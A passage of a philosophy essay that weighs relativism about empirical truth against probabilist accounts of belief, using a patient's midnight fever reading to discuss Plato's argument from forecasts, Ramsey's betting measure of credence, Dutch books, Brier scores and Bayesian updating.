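Lockie argues in *Relativism and Reflexivity* (2003) that strong forms of relativism are either the one absolute truth, and so an exception to themselves, or only "true for" the relativist. A relativist who limits her thesis to empirical claims faces a similar choice about each claim. Suppose that at five past midnight it is true for the patient that he stayed below 38.0 °C. She must then say whether it is true for everyone, or only for some people, that this is true for him.

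If it is true for everyone that the wind is cold for the patient, the regress stops. Burnyeat stops it there with a translation rule, which MacFarlane quotes: the proposition that the wind is cold is true relative to the patient if and only if it is true absolutely that the wind is cold for the patient. There are then many absolute truths about what is so for whom, and many of them are empirical. If what is true for the patient depends on what he believes, other people can find it out by asking him and watching what he does. The relativist would have to explain why a fact about his opinions is the same for everyone when a fact about his temperature is not, although both are about the same man and the nurse learns both by observing him.

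The claim that it is true for the patient that he stayed below 38.0 °C may itself be true only for some people, such as the nurse. We can then ask for whom it is true that the claim is true for the nurse, and so on without end. Boghossian argued in 2006 that a global relativist who accepts this regress ends up asserting an infinitely long proposition that nobody could express or understand.

Moruzzi answers that Boghossian's argument targets the wrong view. It assumes that when the patient says he stayed below 38.0 °C, he really means "relative to me, I stayed below 38.0 °C". Someone who thinks the words contain a hidden reference to the speaker might accept this, but a relativist about truth thinks the patient asserts the plain proposition about his temperature, and that its truth depends on who assesses it. So what he asserts never gets longer. The questions can go on forever, but a believer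 in absolute truth can also keep asking whether it is true that it is true that the patient has a temperature, and nobody treats that as an objection.

This is a good reply to the charge of infinite propositions, but it leaves the relativist unable to describe the sickroom in terms that everyone there has to accept. The nurse might think the claim is true for the physician and false for the patient, while the physician thinks it is true for all three, and no further fact would settle which of them had described the dispute correctly. Hilary Putnam, whom Erginel cites, held that we cannot even grasp relative truth unless it rests on some absolute truth about what is relative to what. That may be too strong, since the two-perspective model is easy enough to follow, but people usually follow it from outside, as an absolute description of two perspectives.

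### What the thermometer shows, and to whom

MacFarlane distinguishes four readings of "true for me" in the case of the wind, and Fine suggests that the phrase means "true in my opinion". We can apply these readings to the dispute at five past midnight, when the physician is convinced that the patient's temperature reached 38.0 °C and the patient is convinced that it did not.

If "true for him" means that he believes it, the relativist's claim is as trivial here as it was for the wind, because the physician already knows that he believes it.

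"True for him" might instead point to a relation between the temperature and the person. Wright (2008), in *Relativism about Truth Itself*, describes a basic kind of relativism in which the correctness of an ordinary description depends on a factor the sentence doesn't mention. For example, Einstein found that two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. But Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, separates discoveries that a property involves more terms than people had thought from the idea that judgments can have only relative truth. Once someone names the frame of reference, the answer to whether the two events are simultaneous in it is the same for everybody. Likewise, if the patient's temperature was 38.2 °C for the physician and 37.6 °C for himself, those would be two absolute truths, and the physician and the patient could accept both.

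It is also unclear what relation to a person would make an empirical claim true for that person. A draught is cold for someone if it feels cold on his skin. But the thermometer was under the patient's tongue, and the physician's body had nothing to do with the reading. If the only relation left is that the physician believes the patient's temperature was 38.2 °C, then saying the claim is true for her is trivial again.

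If objects are private, the physician's belief is about one temperature and the patient's is about another, so neither denies what the other says. Erginel notes that agreement disappears too. If the nurse sides with the physician, different facts make their beliefs true, one in the nurse's world and one in the physician's. Two people who both read 38.2 on the display would not have agreed about anything. The patient and the physician thought they had accepted a common thermometer at nine o'clock, but they could not have done so.

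That leaves the view that truth itself is relative. On this view, the same proposition about a patient's temperature can be true for one person and false for another, even when both use the same thermometer. *Neo-Meilandian Truth-Relativism of a Weak Sort* builds on Jack Meiland's 1977 proposal that absolute truth is a relation between a statement and the world, while relative truth is a relation between a statement, the world, and a person or outlook. The proposal gives relative truth a clear form but doesn't explain how a person or outlook could affect a temperature.

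The reviewer of Hales's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the same difficulty with claims about the soul. The reviewer allows that human interests might help make moral claims true and might vary, so relative truth in morals is at least intelligible. But a person either survives the death of his body or doesn't, and can't survive it in one perspective only. The claims about the broth and the fever differ in the same way. The patient's palate may well help make it true that the broth is tasty, but neither his outlook nor the physician's seems to help make it true that his temperature reached 38.0 °C.

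Someone who thinks the truth about whether a patient has a fever is relative should say what the thermometer will show, and to whom. Answering doesn't require a standpoint outside every framework, because we can ask the patient and the physician separately what it will show.

Perhaps the display shows 38.2 °C to her and 37.6 °C to the patient. Then they must also observe the reading's effects differently, or explain them differently. Suppose the thermometer beeps at 38.0 °C and prints the reading on a slip of paper, and the nurse fetches ice when it beeps. The patient must hear no beep, read 37.6 on the slip, and either see no ice or have another explanation for it. The same applies to each new observation that could bring the two into agreement. If this never ends, they share no thermometer, slip or nurse, and the relativist has gone back to private objects.

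Perhaps they both see 38.2 on the display. The patient could still insist that he stayed below 38.0 °C and that the thermometer is faulty, but that is another empirical claim, which a second thermometer could help check. More probably he will change his mind, because at nine he believed that he would stay below 38.0 °C and by midnight he has seen that he didn't.

### The argument from the future

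Plato saw that forecasts are a special difficulty for Protagoras. In the later passage of the *Theaetetus* that contains the fever example, Socrates begins with laws, which cities make for the sake of future benefits and which often fail to bring them. He then asks whether a man has within himself the standard for judging future things, as he supposedly has for judging what he senses now. When Socrates asks whether the layman's and the physician's forecasts could both come true, Theodorus answers that this would be ridiculous.

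Socrates adds other cases. A winegrower can tell better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet. A musician can tell better than a gymnastics teacher what will sound in tune, even to the gymnastics teacher. A cook can judge better than an untrained guest how much the guest will enjoy the dinner. Protagoras himself claimed that he could tell better than any layman which speeches would persuade people in court, and his pupils paid him a great deal for it.

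Theodorus gives no reason for calling the double outcome ridiculous, and a reader who accepts that the same wind can be cold for one person and warm for another may want one. Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, supplies a reason. He takes Plato's main target to be the claim that all of a person's beliefs about how things will appear to that same person are true for him, which is narrower than relativism in general. Socrates says he will not argue about what is pleasant to someone now or was in the past. In most of the examples, the layman forecasts his own sensations, so the expert is forecasting the layman's sensations too.

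Keeling gives the example of a drinker who expects a wine to taste dry to him tomorrow and a winegrower who expects it to taste sweet to the drinker. If each forecast is merely true for the person who made it, the wine will taste dry to the drinker, and the winegrower's skill has done nothing for him. If it tastes sweet to him, his forecast was false even for him. She might persuade him beforehand, so that he expects sweetness and the wine does taste sweet to him, but his original forecast was still false. Protagoras thinks that experts can improve how things appear to other people, so he can't also think that those people are always right about how things will appear to them.

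Several scholars consider this Plato's best argument against Protagoras, and Keeling quotes David Sedley calling it the "decisive knockout blow". Keeling himself claims only that the argument shows two of Protagoras's beliefs to be inconsistent. A relativist with no reputation to protect could drop the belief about experts. She would then have to say that no winegrower, cook or physician is better than a layman at predicting what will happen, which is very hard to believe but consistent with her relativism.

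A simpler version of the argument doesn't need experts. Suppose that the patient was sure in the morning that he would feel cool in the evening, and in the evening he feels hot. Consider three claims that Protagoras might want to make about him:

- Whatever he believes about how he is going to feel is true for him.
- Whatever he feels at the time is so for him.
- The man who feels hot in the evening is the man who made the forecast, and the forecast was about this feeling.

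These can't all be true on a day when he is surprised. Keeling quotes John Cooper, who explains that only a later judgment about the present can confirm a judgment about the future. The patient's evening judgment can therefore refute his morning one, even if nobody else has any say about what he feels. Likewise, if he expected the thermometer to stay below 38.0 and then reads 38.2 on it himself, he was wrong by his own reading, whatever the physician thinks.

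The obvious solution is to abandon the first claim and hold that people are infallible about their present sensations but not about their future ones. Socrates admits that opinions about momentary feelings are much harder to refute. This position is respectable, but under it the patient has no private truth at nine o'clock about what will happen at midnight.

### A different person every moment

A determined relativist can abandon the third claim instead. Plato has Protagoras suggest this in a passage about memory, where he wonders whether someone who keeps changing is one person or an endless series of different people. Truth would then be relative to a person at a moment, so that, in a phrase of Burnyeat's that Keeling quotes, "Monday's present does not become Tuesday's past". A forecast made in the morning is true for the man of that morning, the heat felt in the evening is true for the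 man of that evening, and no single man is ever wrong.

The relativist might hope to avoid such a drastic step by appealing to memory. Erginel notes that it may seem to the patient in the evening that he had expected to feel hot all along, in which case, for him in the evening, he had. This removes the conflict in that case, but not when he remembers expecting otherwise and is surprised.

Dividing the person into moments removes the contradiction, but it would remove any other contradiction too. As Timothy Chappell observes, Protagoras could divide himself between the premises of an argument, so that no one would ever have to accept the conclusion. Dividing the person also rules out expertise. According to Keeling, a winegrower's skill consists partly in knowing how a wine will taste to the man in front of her, but on this view a different person will drink it.

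The position has the most trouble accounting for action. Suppose a patient took a tablet at eight o'clock because he believed he would feel better by ten. A relativist who divides people into moments can understand this belief in two ways.

The claim made at eight may be about what the man at ten will feel, as he will feel it. Then the man at ten is the measure of whether it is true, and the man at eight can be mistaken. Error is possible again, but it is now a mismatch between what one momentary person claims and what another feels. Philosophers who think, for reasons unconnected with relativism, that a person is a series of momentary stages can easily accept this, because they never claimed that the earlier stages were infallible.

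Alternatively, the belief may be only about how ten o'clock is for the man at eight. He can't be wrong about that, but it has no bearing on what anybody will feel at ten. Holding the belief is enough to make it true, even if he leaves the tablet in its box, so he has no reason to take the tablet. If he wants the man at ten to be comfortable, he needs a forecast of that man's comfort, and that forecast could be wrong.

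If a belief is guaranteed to be true whatever happens later, no one can use it to decide what to do now. People could still go on taking tablets from habit, or because it seems right at the time, and a relativist might be content to describe all human action that way.

### Which versions remain

Some of these positions are incoherent. One is that all opinions are absolutely true even though people contradict each other about the same things. Another is that every proposition is true only in some perspectives, and that this claim is itself absolutely true. A third is that a person who persists over time is always right about what he will feel and what he does feel, although he is sometimes surprised. Using "true for him" to mean "believed by him" is coherent but trivial. Truths about relations to persons need not be trivial, but they are absolute, so an opponent of relativism can accept them.

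Global relativism about truth and relativism about momentary persons are both coherent, and their drawbacks depend on what their supporters want to do. Someone who never needs to tell an opponent that he has overlooked something, and never needs to rely on a forecast, could accept either. The patient and the physician can't, because they have to decide by about half past nine whether to give the patient another tablet, and to do that they need a belief about what will happen at midnight that could turn out to be false.

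## The probabilist view of belief: bets, coherence and scores

Probabilists hold that the strength of a belief shows in what a person would do, and they judge the belief by what happens afterwards.

### Belief as readiness to act

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey considered what it means to believe something to the extent of two-thirds. He proposed that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He thought it was plainly false that stronger beliefs come with stronger feelings of conviction, because people feel hardly anything about the things they take for granted. The physician has no strong feeling that the floor will hold her, although she stakes her safety on it at every step.

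A belief need not lead to action. Arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because it would kill anyone who did. In the same way, someone who rarely thinks about the shape of the Earth still has a belief about it, which would guide her if she had to plan a long voyage. Ramsey also pointed out that physicists measured an electric current by how far it deflected a needle when they could still only guess what a current was.

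His main example is a traveller at a crossroads, who takes the road he thinks is probably right and then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will walk to check. Let *p* be his credence that he is on the right road, *r* the value to him of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *f(x)* the trouble of walking *x* yards to ask. If he carries on without asking, he expects *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. If he asks, he is certain to reach the right place and gets *r* − *f(x)*. Asking therefore pays as long as *f(x)* is less than (1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*). If *d* is the greatest distance he would walk, his credence is

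*p* = 1 − *f(d)* / (*r* − *w*).

Suppose reaching the right destination is worth 10 units more to a traveller than reaching the wrong one, and he would accept at most 3 units of trouble to ask the way. We can infer from these preferences, without him stating a number, that his credence that he is on the right road is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

The physician faces a similar choice at ten o'clock. She can stay the night and lose sleep, a harm of 3 units, or go home, which leads to a harm of 10 units if the patient's temperature reaches 38.0 °C while she is away. Her credence that it will is 0.7, so she expects a harm of 7 units from leaving, and she stays. The patient, whose credence is 0.2, expects a harm of 2 units and would send her home.

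These calculations assume that people weigh each possible result by their credence in it and choose the action with the best total. Ramsey knew that this isn't true of everyone all the time. He compared the assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which engineers still use although physicists know it is false.

### The bet on midnight

A more direct way to measure a person's credence is to offer them a bet. Consider a ticket that pays £1 if the patient reaches 38.0 °C by midnight and nothing if he doesn't. To someone with a credence of 0.7, the ticket is worth 0.7 × £1, or £0.70. She should be willing to buy it for less and sell it for more. Her betting price, the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell, is £0.70, and the patient's is £0.20.

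Suppose she buys the ticket from him for £0.45. She expects it to pay her £0.70, so she expects to gain £0.25. He receives £0.45 and expects to pay out £0.20, so he expects to gain £0.25 too. But she gains £0.55 from him if his temperature reaches 38.0 °C, and he gains £0.45 from her if it doesn't. Together they expect a profit of £0.50, although their combined profit will be zero either way.

Any price between £0.20 and £0.70 would have attracted them both. A lower price would have shifted expected profit from him to her, but the total would still have been £0.50, the gap between their credences multiplied by the £1 stake.

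### Why a bet is evidence of a credence and not its definition

Some probabilists have gone further and defined a person's credence as her betting price. This definition has serious problems, several of which Ramsey noticed. He thought betting was a fundamentally sound but inexact way to measure credence.

An extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the value of owning *n* pounds grows only as the logarithm of *n*. An exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies this to someone who owns £1 and has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. For £0.40 he can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, so his expected profit is £0.10. He would end up with either £1.60 or £0.60, whose logarithms are about 0.47 and −0.51. These average −0.02, which is less than 0, the logarithm of the £1 he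 already has, so he turns down the ticket. An observer who took his betting price for his credence would wrongly put it below 0.4. Smaller stakes reduce this distortion, but Ramsey noted that people then don't bother to think about the bet.

People also have feelings about gambling. The physician may think it indecent to profit from a patient's fever and refuse the ticket at any price. The patient may want to buy one despite his low credence, because £1 would be some consolation for a bad night.

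Making a bet can even change the chance of the outcome being bet on. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* traces a family of objections to the fact that a person's credence in a claim can differ from her credence that the claim would hold if she bet on it. In the textbook's extreme case, someone is almost certain that he will make no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay £0.90 for a ticket that pays £1 if he makes none. In the sickroom, once the patient has sold his ticket, he has a reason to secretly take another tablet. The physician should therefore offer less than £0.70, although her credence about a night without bets is still 0.7.

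Ramsey's own theory avoids money by using choices between things that the person wants for their own sake. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the method, which we can apply to the patient's breakfast:

1. Find a claim whose truth doesn't matter to the patient, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. Offer him toast if there is a storm and porridge if there isn't, or the reverse. If he prefers toast to porridge but doesn't mind which of these arrangements he gets, his credence in the storm is 0.5.
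2. Use the storm to build a scale of value. Count toast as 1 and porridge as 0. If he would equally accept an egg for certain or toast-or-porridge depending on the storm, the egg is worth 0.5. Further comparisons of this kind fill in the scale.
3. Offer him toast if he reaches 38.0 °C and porridge if he doesn't. If he would exchange this for a certain breakfast worth 0.2, his credence that he will reach 38.0 °C is 0.2, provided that a fever wouldn't change how much he enjoys either meal.

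This method separates how strongly the patient believes something from how much he wants it, which a single bet in money can't do. It still assumes that he chooses by expected value. Bradley finds little justification for that assumption in Ramsey's essay, and thinks this weakens Ramsey's case that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. The method also doesn't stop an offer from changing the patient's behaviour.

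The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credence by preferences of any kind. They imagine a Zen monk who has credences about the world but doesn't prefer any outcome to any other. Neither his bets nor his other choices would reveal his credences, yet he still seems to have them. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic concept that we shouldn't try to define in terms of anything else.

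The best reply to these objections is that bets are evidence of credences rather than definitions of them. Joyce (1998) makes the point with thermometers in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. If "temperature" meant whatever thermometers measure, we couldn't sensibly ask whether thermometers track anything important or whether different ones will agree. The physician treats a reading as evidence about the patient's body, and discounts it if the patient has just drunk hot tea. She can also treat his betting price as evidence about his state of mind, and discount it if he is poor or hates gambling. Bradley thinks Ramsey saw bets in much this way, although Ramsey also wrote that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it.

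### Credences that guarantee a loss

The laws of probability put three requirements on credences. A credence can't be below 0 or above 1. A claim that is certain to be true gets a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of the credences in each. A person whose credences meet these requirements is coherent.

Suppose the nurse has a credence of 0.7 that the patient will reach 38.0 °C and a credence of 0.5 that he won't. By her own credences, £0.70 is a fair price for a ticket on the first claim and £0.50 for a ticket on the second, so she pays £1.20 for both. Exactly one of the tickets will pay £1.00, so she is certain to lose £0.20. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, she would have sold the two tickets for £0.90 and then paid out £1.00.

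Incoherence can be harder to spot when someone has opinions about several possibilities. Suppose the nurse's credence is 0.4 that the highest reading will be between 38.0 and 38.9 °C, 0.2 that it will be 39.0 °C or more, and 0.5 that it will be 38.0 °C or more. Each number looks reasonable alone. But she would buy tickets on the first two claims for £0.60 in total and sell a ticket on the third for £0.50. Whatever she collects from the tickets she bought, she must pay out on the one she sold, so she loses £0.10 in every case.

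Ramsey observed that anyone who breaks the laws of probability is open to a set of bets like this. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who called himself a relativist, published the first proof. Conversely, a coherent person is safe from Dutch books if she accepts only bets on which she expects, by her own credences, not to lose. The expected gain from several bets together is the sum of the expected gains from each, so she doesn't expect to lose on the whole set either, and there must be at least one possible outcome in which she doesn't lose.

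The patient's credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are coherent, and so are the physician's of 0.7 and 0.3. A middleman could still make a profit of £0.40, whatever the thermometer showed, by buying a ticket from the patient for £0.25 and selling it to the physician for £0.65. But neither the patient nor the physician would be certain to lose, and coherence does not require either of them to adopt the other's credences.

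Why should a loss of money count against a belief? As the textbook points out, a rich eccentric might reward people for incoherent credences, and that wouldn't make those credences rational. One answer, which Joyce takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is that the loss only dramatizes an inconsistency. The nurse's two tickets together amount to £1.00 in cash, yet she values them at £1.20, so she puts different values on the same thing depending on how it is described. Ramsey made a similar point when he wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented to her, which he called absurd.

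*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* restates the argument without defining credences by bets. For anyone with incoherent credences, we can imagine a counterpart with exactly the same beliefs who cares only about money and always chooses by expected gain. This counterpart would accept a sure loss on claims that her betting doesn't affect, and it is irrational to do that knowingly when she could avoid it. Her love of money is odd but consistent, and her way of choosing is correct, so the fault must lie in her beliefs, which the original person shares. The restated argument is better than the original but has many assumptions, including that choosing by expected gain is correct, which some philosophers deny.

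### Scoring a forecast

A bet needs two people and a price, but we can score a single forecast once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The scores of the patient and the physician, and their gains from the bet at £0.45, are as follows.

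| Outcome at midnight | Physician's score (0.7) | Patient's score (0.2) | Physician's gain | Patient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has reached 38.0 °C | 0.09 | 0.64 | £0.55 | −£0.55 |
| He has stayed below it | 0.49 | 0.04 | −£0.45 | £0.45 |

In each row, the difference between the two Brier scores equals the amount that changes hands. The same holds for any two credences if the ticket pays twice the gap between them and its price per unit of payout is halfway between them. Here the gap is 0.5, so the ticket pays 1.

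The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster's credence is *c* and she reports the number *x*. Her expected score is

*c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

She can't change the second term, and the first falls to its minimum of zero when she reports what she believes. The physician expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.25 if she exaggerates and reports 0.9. She expects the patient's forecast of 0.2 to score 0.46, while he expects his own to score 0.16 and hers 0.41, so each expects to beat the other by 0.25.

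Not every penalty works like this. If the score were the distance between report and outcome, rather than its square, the physician would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so she would do best to claim a certainty she doesn't have.

### Accuracy without money

Joyce wanted an argument for coherence that someone with no interest in money or preferences would have to accept. He quotes the objection of Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara that a guaranteed loss of money is irrelevant to whether a person's beliefs are true. On his view, people should want their credences to be accurate, which means high for truths and low for falsehoods. He argues that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out.

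We can check this with the nurse's credences of 0.7 and 0.5. If the patient reaches 38.0 °C, the first claim is true and the second false, so her total Brier score is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. If he doesn't, it is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. Now take a second nurse with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. Her total is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 in the first case and 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 in the second. The second nurse scores better by 0.02 either way, so the first could have known before reading the thermometer that other credences would score better than hers.

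Geometry explains why such an improvement always exists. We can plot each pair of credences as a point, with the credence in the first claim on the horizontal axis and the credence in the second on the vertical axis. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the line between them. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either outcome is 0.02 greater from (0.7, 0.5) than from (0.6, 0.4), because 0.02 is the squared distance between those two points.

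No other credences improve on the patient's or the physician's in this way, because both lie on the line, and moving along it towards one outcome means moving away from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes such arguments as dominance reasoning, which rejects an option when another would do better however the world turned out.

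The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a case in which the plain distance reverses the result. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and someone has a credence of 1/3 in each. Her distances from the truth are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3. Someone with a credence of 0 in all three is incoherent, since he is certain that none is true, but his distances add up to only 1.

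Joyce lists conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, rather than simply assuming the squared distance. The plain distance fails the condition that, when two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's reasons show only that the halfway set should be no less accurate. With this weaker condition, the argument no longer works for every measure.

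A later defence starts from what a good score should reward. Suppose a forecaster must give the same credence, *x*, to three claims, of which two are true. The best credence seems to be 2/3. Under the squared distance it is, because the total, 2(1 − *x*)² + *x*², is smallest at 2/3. Under the plain distance the total is 2 − *x*, so her best option is certainty in all three claims, including the false one. Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew showed that if a score is continuous, adds up across claims and always rewards the true proportion, it also makes honest reporting the best policy. This is a good reason to reject the plain distance, though a critic can still ask why a score should reward the proportion.

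Williams's *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief* finds in Joyce's argument a plausible explanation of why consistency matters, namely that it matters to anyone who wants true beliefs. A follower of Protagoras could hardly accept that explanation. If whatever a person believes is true for her, she can get a perfect accuracy score on any claim by becoming certain of it. She would have no use for a blood test, because her score would depend only on her confidence.

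### Yellow toadstools

Coherence is a modest standard. Someone whose credence that the patient's temperature will reach 45 °C by midnight is 0.99 is coherent if his credence that it won't is 0.01. Ramsey therefore distinguished the logic of consistency, which includes the laws of probability, from the logic of truth. He wrote that we want our beliefs to be consistent "not merely with one another but also with the facts".

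Ramsey distinguished credences from degrees of truth. Someone who has a credence of 1/3 that the patient's temperature will reach 38.0 °C and he will sleep well, and 1/3 that it will reach 38.0 °C and he will sleep badly, must have a credence of 2/3 that it will reach 38.0 °C. But Ramsey thought it "sheer nonsense" to say that if each of the first two claims is one-third true, the third must be two-thirds true. The laws of probability concern how beliefs fit together, and the patient's temperature either reaches 38.0 °C or doesn't.

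To explain how a partial belief can fit the facts, Ramsey turned from single opinions to the habits that produce them. For example, a man might have the habit of expecting any yellow toadstool he sees to be unwholesome. If he is going to think the same way about all yellow toadstools, the best credence for him to have is the proportion of them that are unwholesome. We can therefore judge a habit by how close its credence comes to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth, even though we can judge a single opinion only by whether it is true.

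The physician has a habit of this kind if she gives 0.7 whenever a blood test looks like tonight's. If she does so on a hundred nights and 70 of the patients reach 38.0 °C, her average Brier score is 0.21, and no other fixed number would have done better. Saying 0.2 every time would have averaged 0.46. If only 20 of the patients reach 38.0 °C, saying 0.7 averages 0.41 and saying 0.2 averages 0.16. A single midnight reading is weak evidence about which habit is better, because even if 0.7 is the right number, three in ten patients should stay below 38.0 °C.

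Ramsey admitted that it is often unclear which cases to group together. In notes from 1928 he imagined knowing the death rate for men of 60 and also that twenty red-haired men of 60 had all lived to 70. He had no rule for deciding what to expect of another red-haired man of 60, and could only consider the evidence and let it work on his mind. The physician has the same difficulty if she must choose between the record of everyone with this blood test and the record of this one man's colds, though her choice will not affect the thermometer's reading at midnight.

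Ramsey also conceded a point that a relativist about justification should welcome. If someone lacks the habit of learning from past cases, we can't prove to him that he is wrong, since our evidence that the habit works comes from past cases. This didn't trouble Ramsey, because we can't test our memories without relying on memory either. The man breaks no law of logic or probability, but he is missing a very useful habit and is much less likely to have true opinions. Ramsey called his view "a kind of pragmatism", but by a habit that works he meant one that leads mostly to true opinions, and he did not mean that an opinion is true because it is useful.

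### The reply to relativism

These ideas give the probabilist an argument against relativism about empirical claims.

1. Beliefs guide acts. The physician buys the ticket, and stays the night, because her credence is 0.7. With a credence of 0.2 she would do neither.
2. The belief does not fix the results of the act. Her confidence can make her buy the ticket, but it can't make the ticket pay.
3. A believer can therefore lose by her own lights. If the physician herself reads 37.6 °C at midnight as the highest temperature of the night, she has lost £0.45, and she needs nobody else's standards to see it.
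4. Two bettors share one settlement. The patient and the physician agreed that the thermometer would decide who pays. If it were true for her that he reached 38.0 °C and true for him that he didn't, she would be entitled to a gain of £0.55 and he to a gain of £0.45, and nobody would have lost the money to pay for them.

The first three steps apply to a person alone. They resemble Plato's argument that what happens in the evening can show a man's morning forecast to be false, but extend it to partial beliefs. Plato asked which of two unqualified predictions would come true. A physician who gives a probability of 0.7 that the patient will reach 38.0 °C hasn't said that this will happen, so a reading of 37.6 °C doesn't make her forecast false. The reading still costs her £0.45 and gives her a worse score than the patient. People's beliefs can therefore be more or less accurate even when they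 are never certain of anything.

The second step requires only that believing something doesn't guarantee it, and anyone who has been surprised has evidence of that. Beliefs can still have effects. A patient who expects to recover may sleep better and run a lower temperature. A relativist who divides people into momentary selves can say that the woman who loses at midnight is not the woman who bought the ticket, but then the buyer had no reason of her own to care whether it would pay.

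Another kind of relativist holds that truth depends on a standpoint, but not that people are always right from their own standpoint. She can accept the first three steps and say that the physician's bet has lost relative to the physician's standpoint at midnight. She might answer the fourth step by saying that the patient and the physician share only a procedure for paying each other, and that agreeing on a procedure isn't the same as sharing a truth. De Finetti would have had some sympathy with that answer. But her view then doesn't differ in practice from the probabilist's in this case, since both expect one reading on the thermometer and one payment.

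### Separate names for belief and reality

In *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives a popular version of this reply that does not use bets. He asks what people who disagree expect to experience. Two people may argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, when one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's mind. Both would expect to hear the same thing if they played back a recording made by the tree, so their dispute is only about a word. The patient and the physician do expect different things, since she would be more surprised than he would by a night of readings below 38.0 °C.

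Yudkowsky allows beliefs about things that aren't experiences. To predict when someone on a roof will hear a dropped bowling ball hit the ground, we need beliefs about gravity and the height of the building. If we believe the building is 120 metres tall, we should expect the crash after about five seconds. He objects to beliefs that connect only to one another. For example, a student might learn that an author belongs to some literary school, and that its members all share some quality, without any idea of what to expect in the author's books.

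In an earlier fable, he imagines a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. When the bucket is empty, the shepherd can go to bed. A visitor fills his own bucket with as many pebbles as he likes and argues that each bucket has the right level for its owner. But the shepherd prefers his bucket because the number of pebbles in it depends on how many sheep are still out, not because it is his. If the number is wrong, he either searches the fields for nothing or finds a dead sheep in the morning.

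When the visitor asks what "reality" adds to "belief", the shepherd replies that he is sometimes surprised even when he has a simple, well-supported theory, so he needs one name for whatever produces his predictions and another for whatever produces the results. The visitor thinks that people's beliefs create their own realities, and he finally tests this view by stepping off a cliff.

The cliff example is a fair test of the view that believing something makes it so, but not of more careful forms of relativism. A relativist who distinguishes truth for a person from that person's opinions has no reason to jump. The argument that we need two names is better because it applies to everyone who makes forecasts, whatever they think about truth.

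A critic can still say that nobody compares a belief with reality itself. When the physician calls the patient's forecast false, she is comparing it with what she now believes about his temperature, so "true" may be just a way of ranking her beliefs above his. Yudkowsky responds to this objection in a later essay, *The Useful Idea of Truth*. He accepts that people make every such comparison in their own heads, but replies that "only reality gets to determine my experimental results". The physician's belief about the temperature changes when light from the display reaches her eyes, and she may see a number she neither expected nor wanted. She would have no reason to look at the display if she were only ranking her beliefs above other people's.

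Meaningness' *Reference*, an essay on a website critical of rationalism, accepts that this account of truth as a match between belief and reality is more or less true, but objects that it is hardly a theory because it doesn't explain how a belief comes to be about one thing and not another. The fable answers this for the simplest case, where each pebble stands for a sheep because that sheep's passing caused it to be put there. It is much less clear what connects a belief about midnight to its subject, since nothing that happens at midnight can have caused the belief.

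Yudkowsky also holds that a claim can be true without making a difference to anyone's experience. Because the universe is expanding, a photon sent towards the gap between galaxies will eventually be so far away that no trace of it could ever return to Earth. He thinks it is still true that the photon goes on existing after that, although nobody on Earth could ever settle a bet on it.

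## How people can differ in evidence and priors about one world

The patient and the physician have three hours to learn more before the thermometer reading settles their bet. Probabilists have a rule for how each should change a credence when new evidence arrives. Two people can follow this rule, see the same evidence and still end up with different credences, so a relativist may suspect that probabilists have conceded her point.

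### Three tests before midnight

Suppose the nurse runs three quick tests soon after nine, and all three are positive. According to the hospital's records, each test is positive for 80 per cent of patients who go on to reach 38.0 °C and for 20 per cent of those who don't. A positive result is therefore four times as probable if the patient will reach 38.0 °C as if he won't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio of the result.

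Before the first result, the physician's credence is 0.7, which corresponds to 700 of 1,000 patients reaching 38.0 °C and 300 not. The test will be positive for 560 of the 700 and for 60 of the 300. Of the 620 patients with a positive result, 560 will reach 38.0 °C, so her credence should rise to 560/620, or 0.90. The patient starts at 0.2, so for him the groups are 200 and 800. The test will be positive for 160 people in each group, so his credence should rise to 0.50.

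Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly. The odds of a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false. The physician's odds are 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the patient's are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The rule is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

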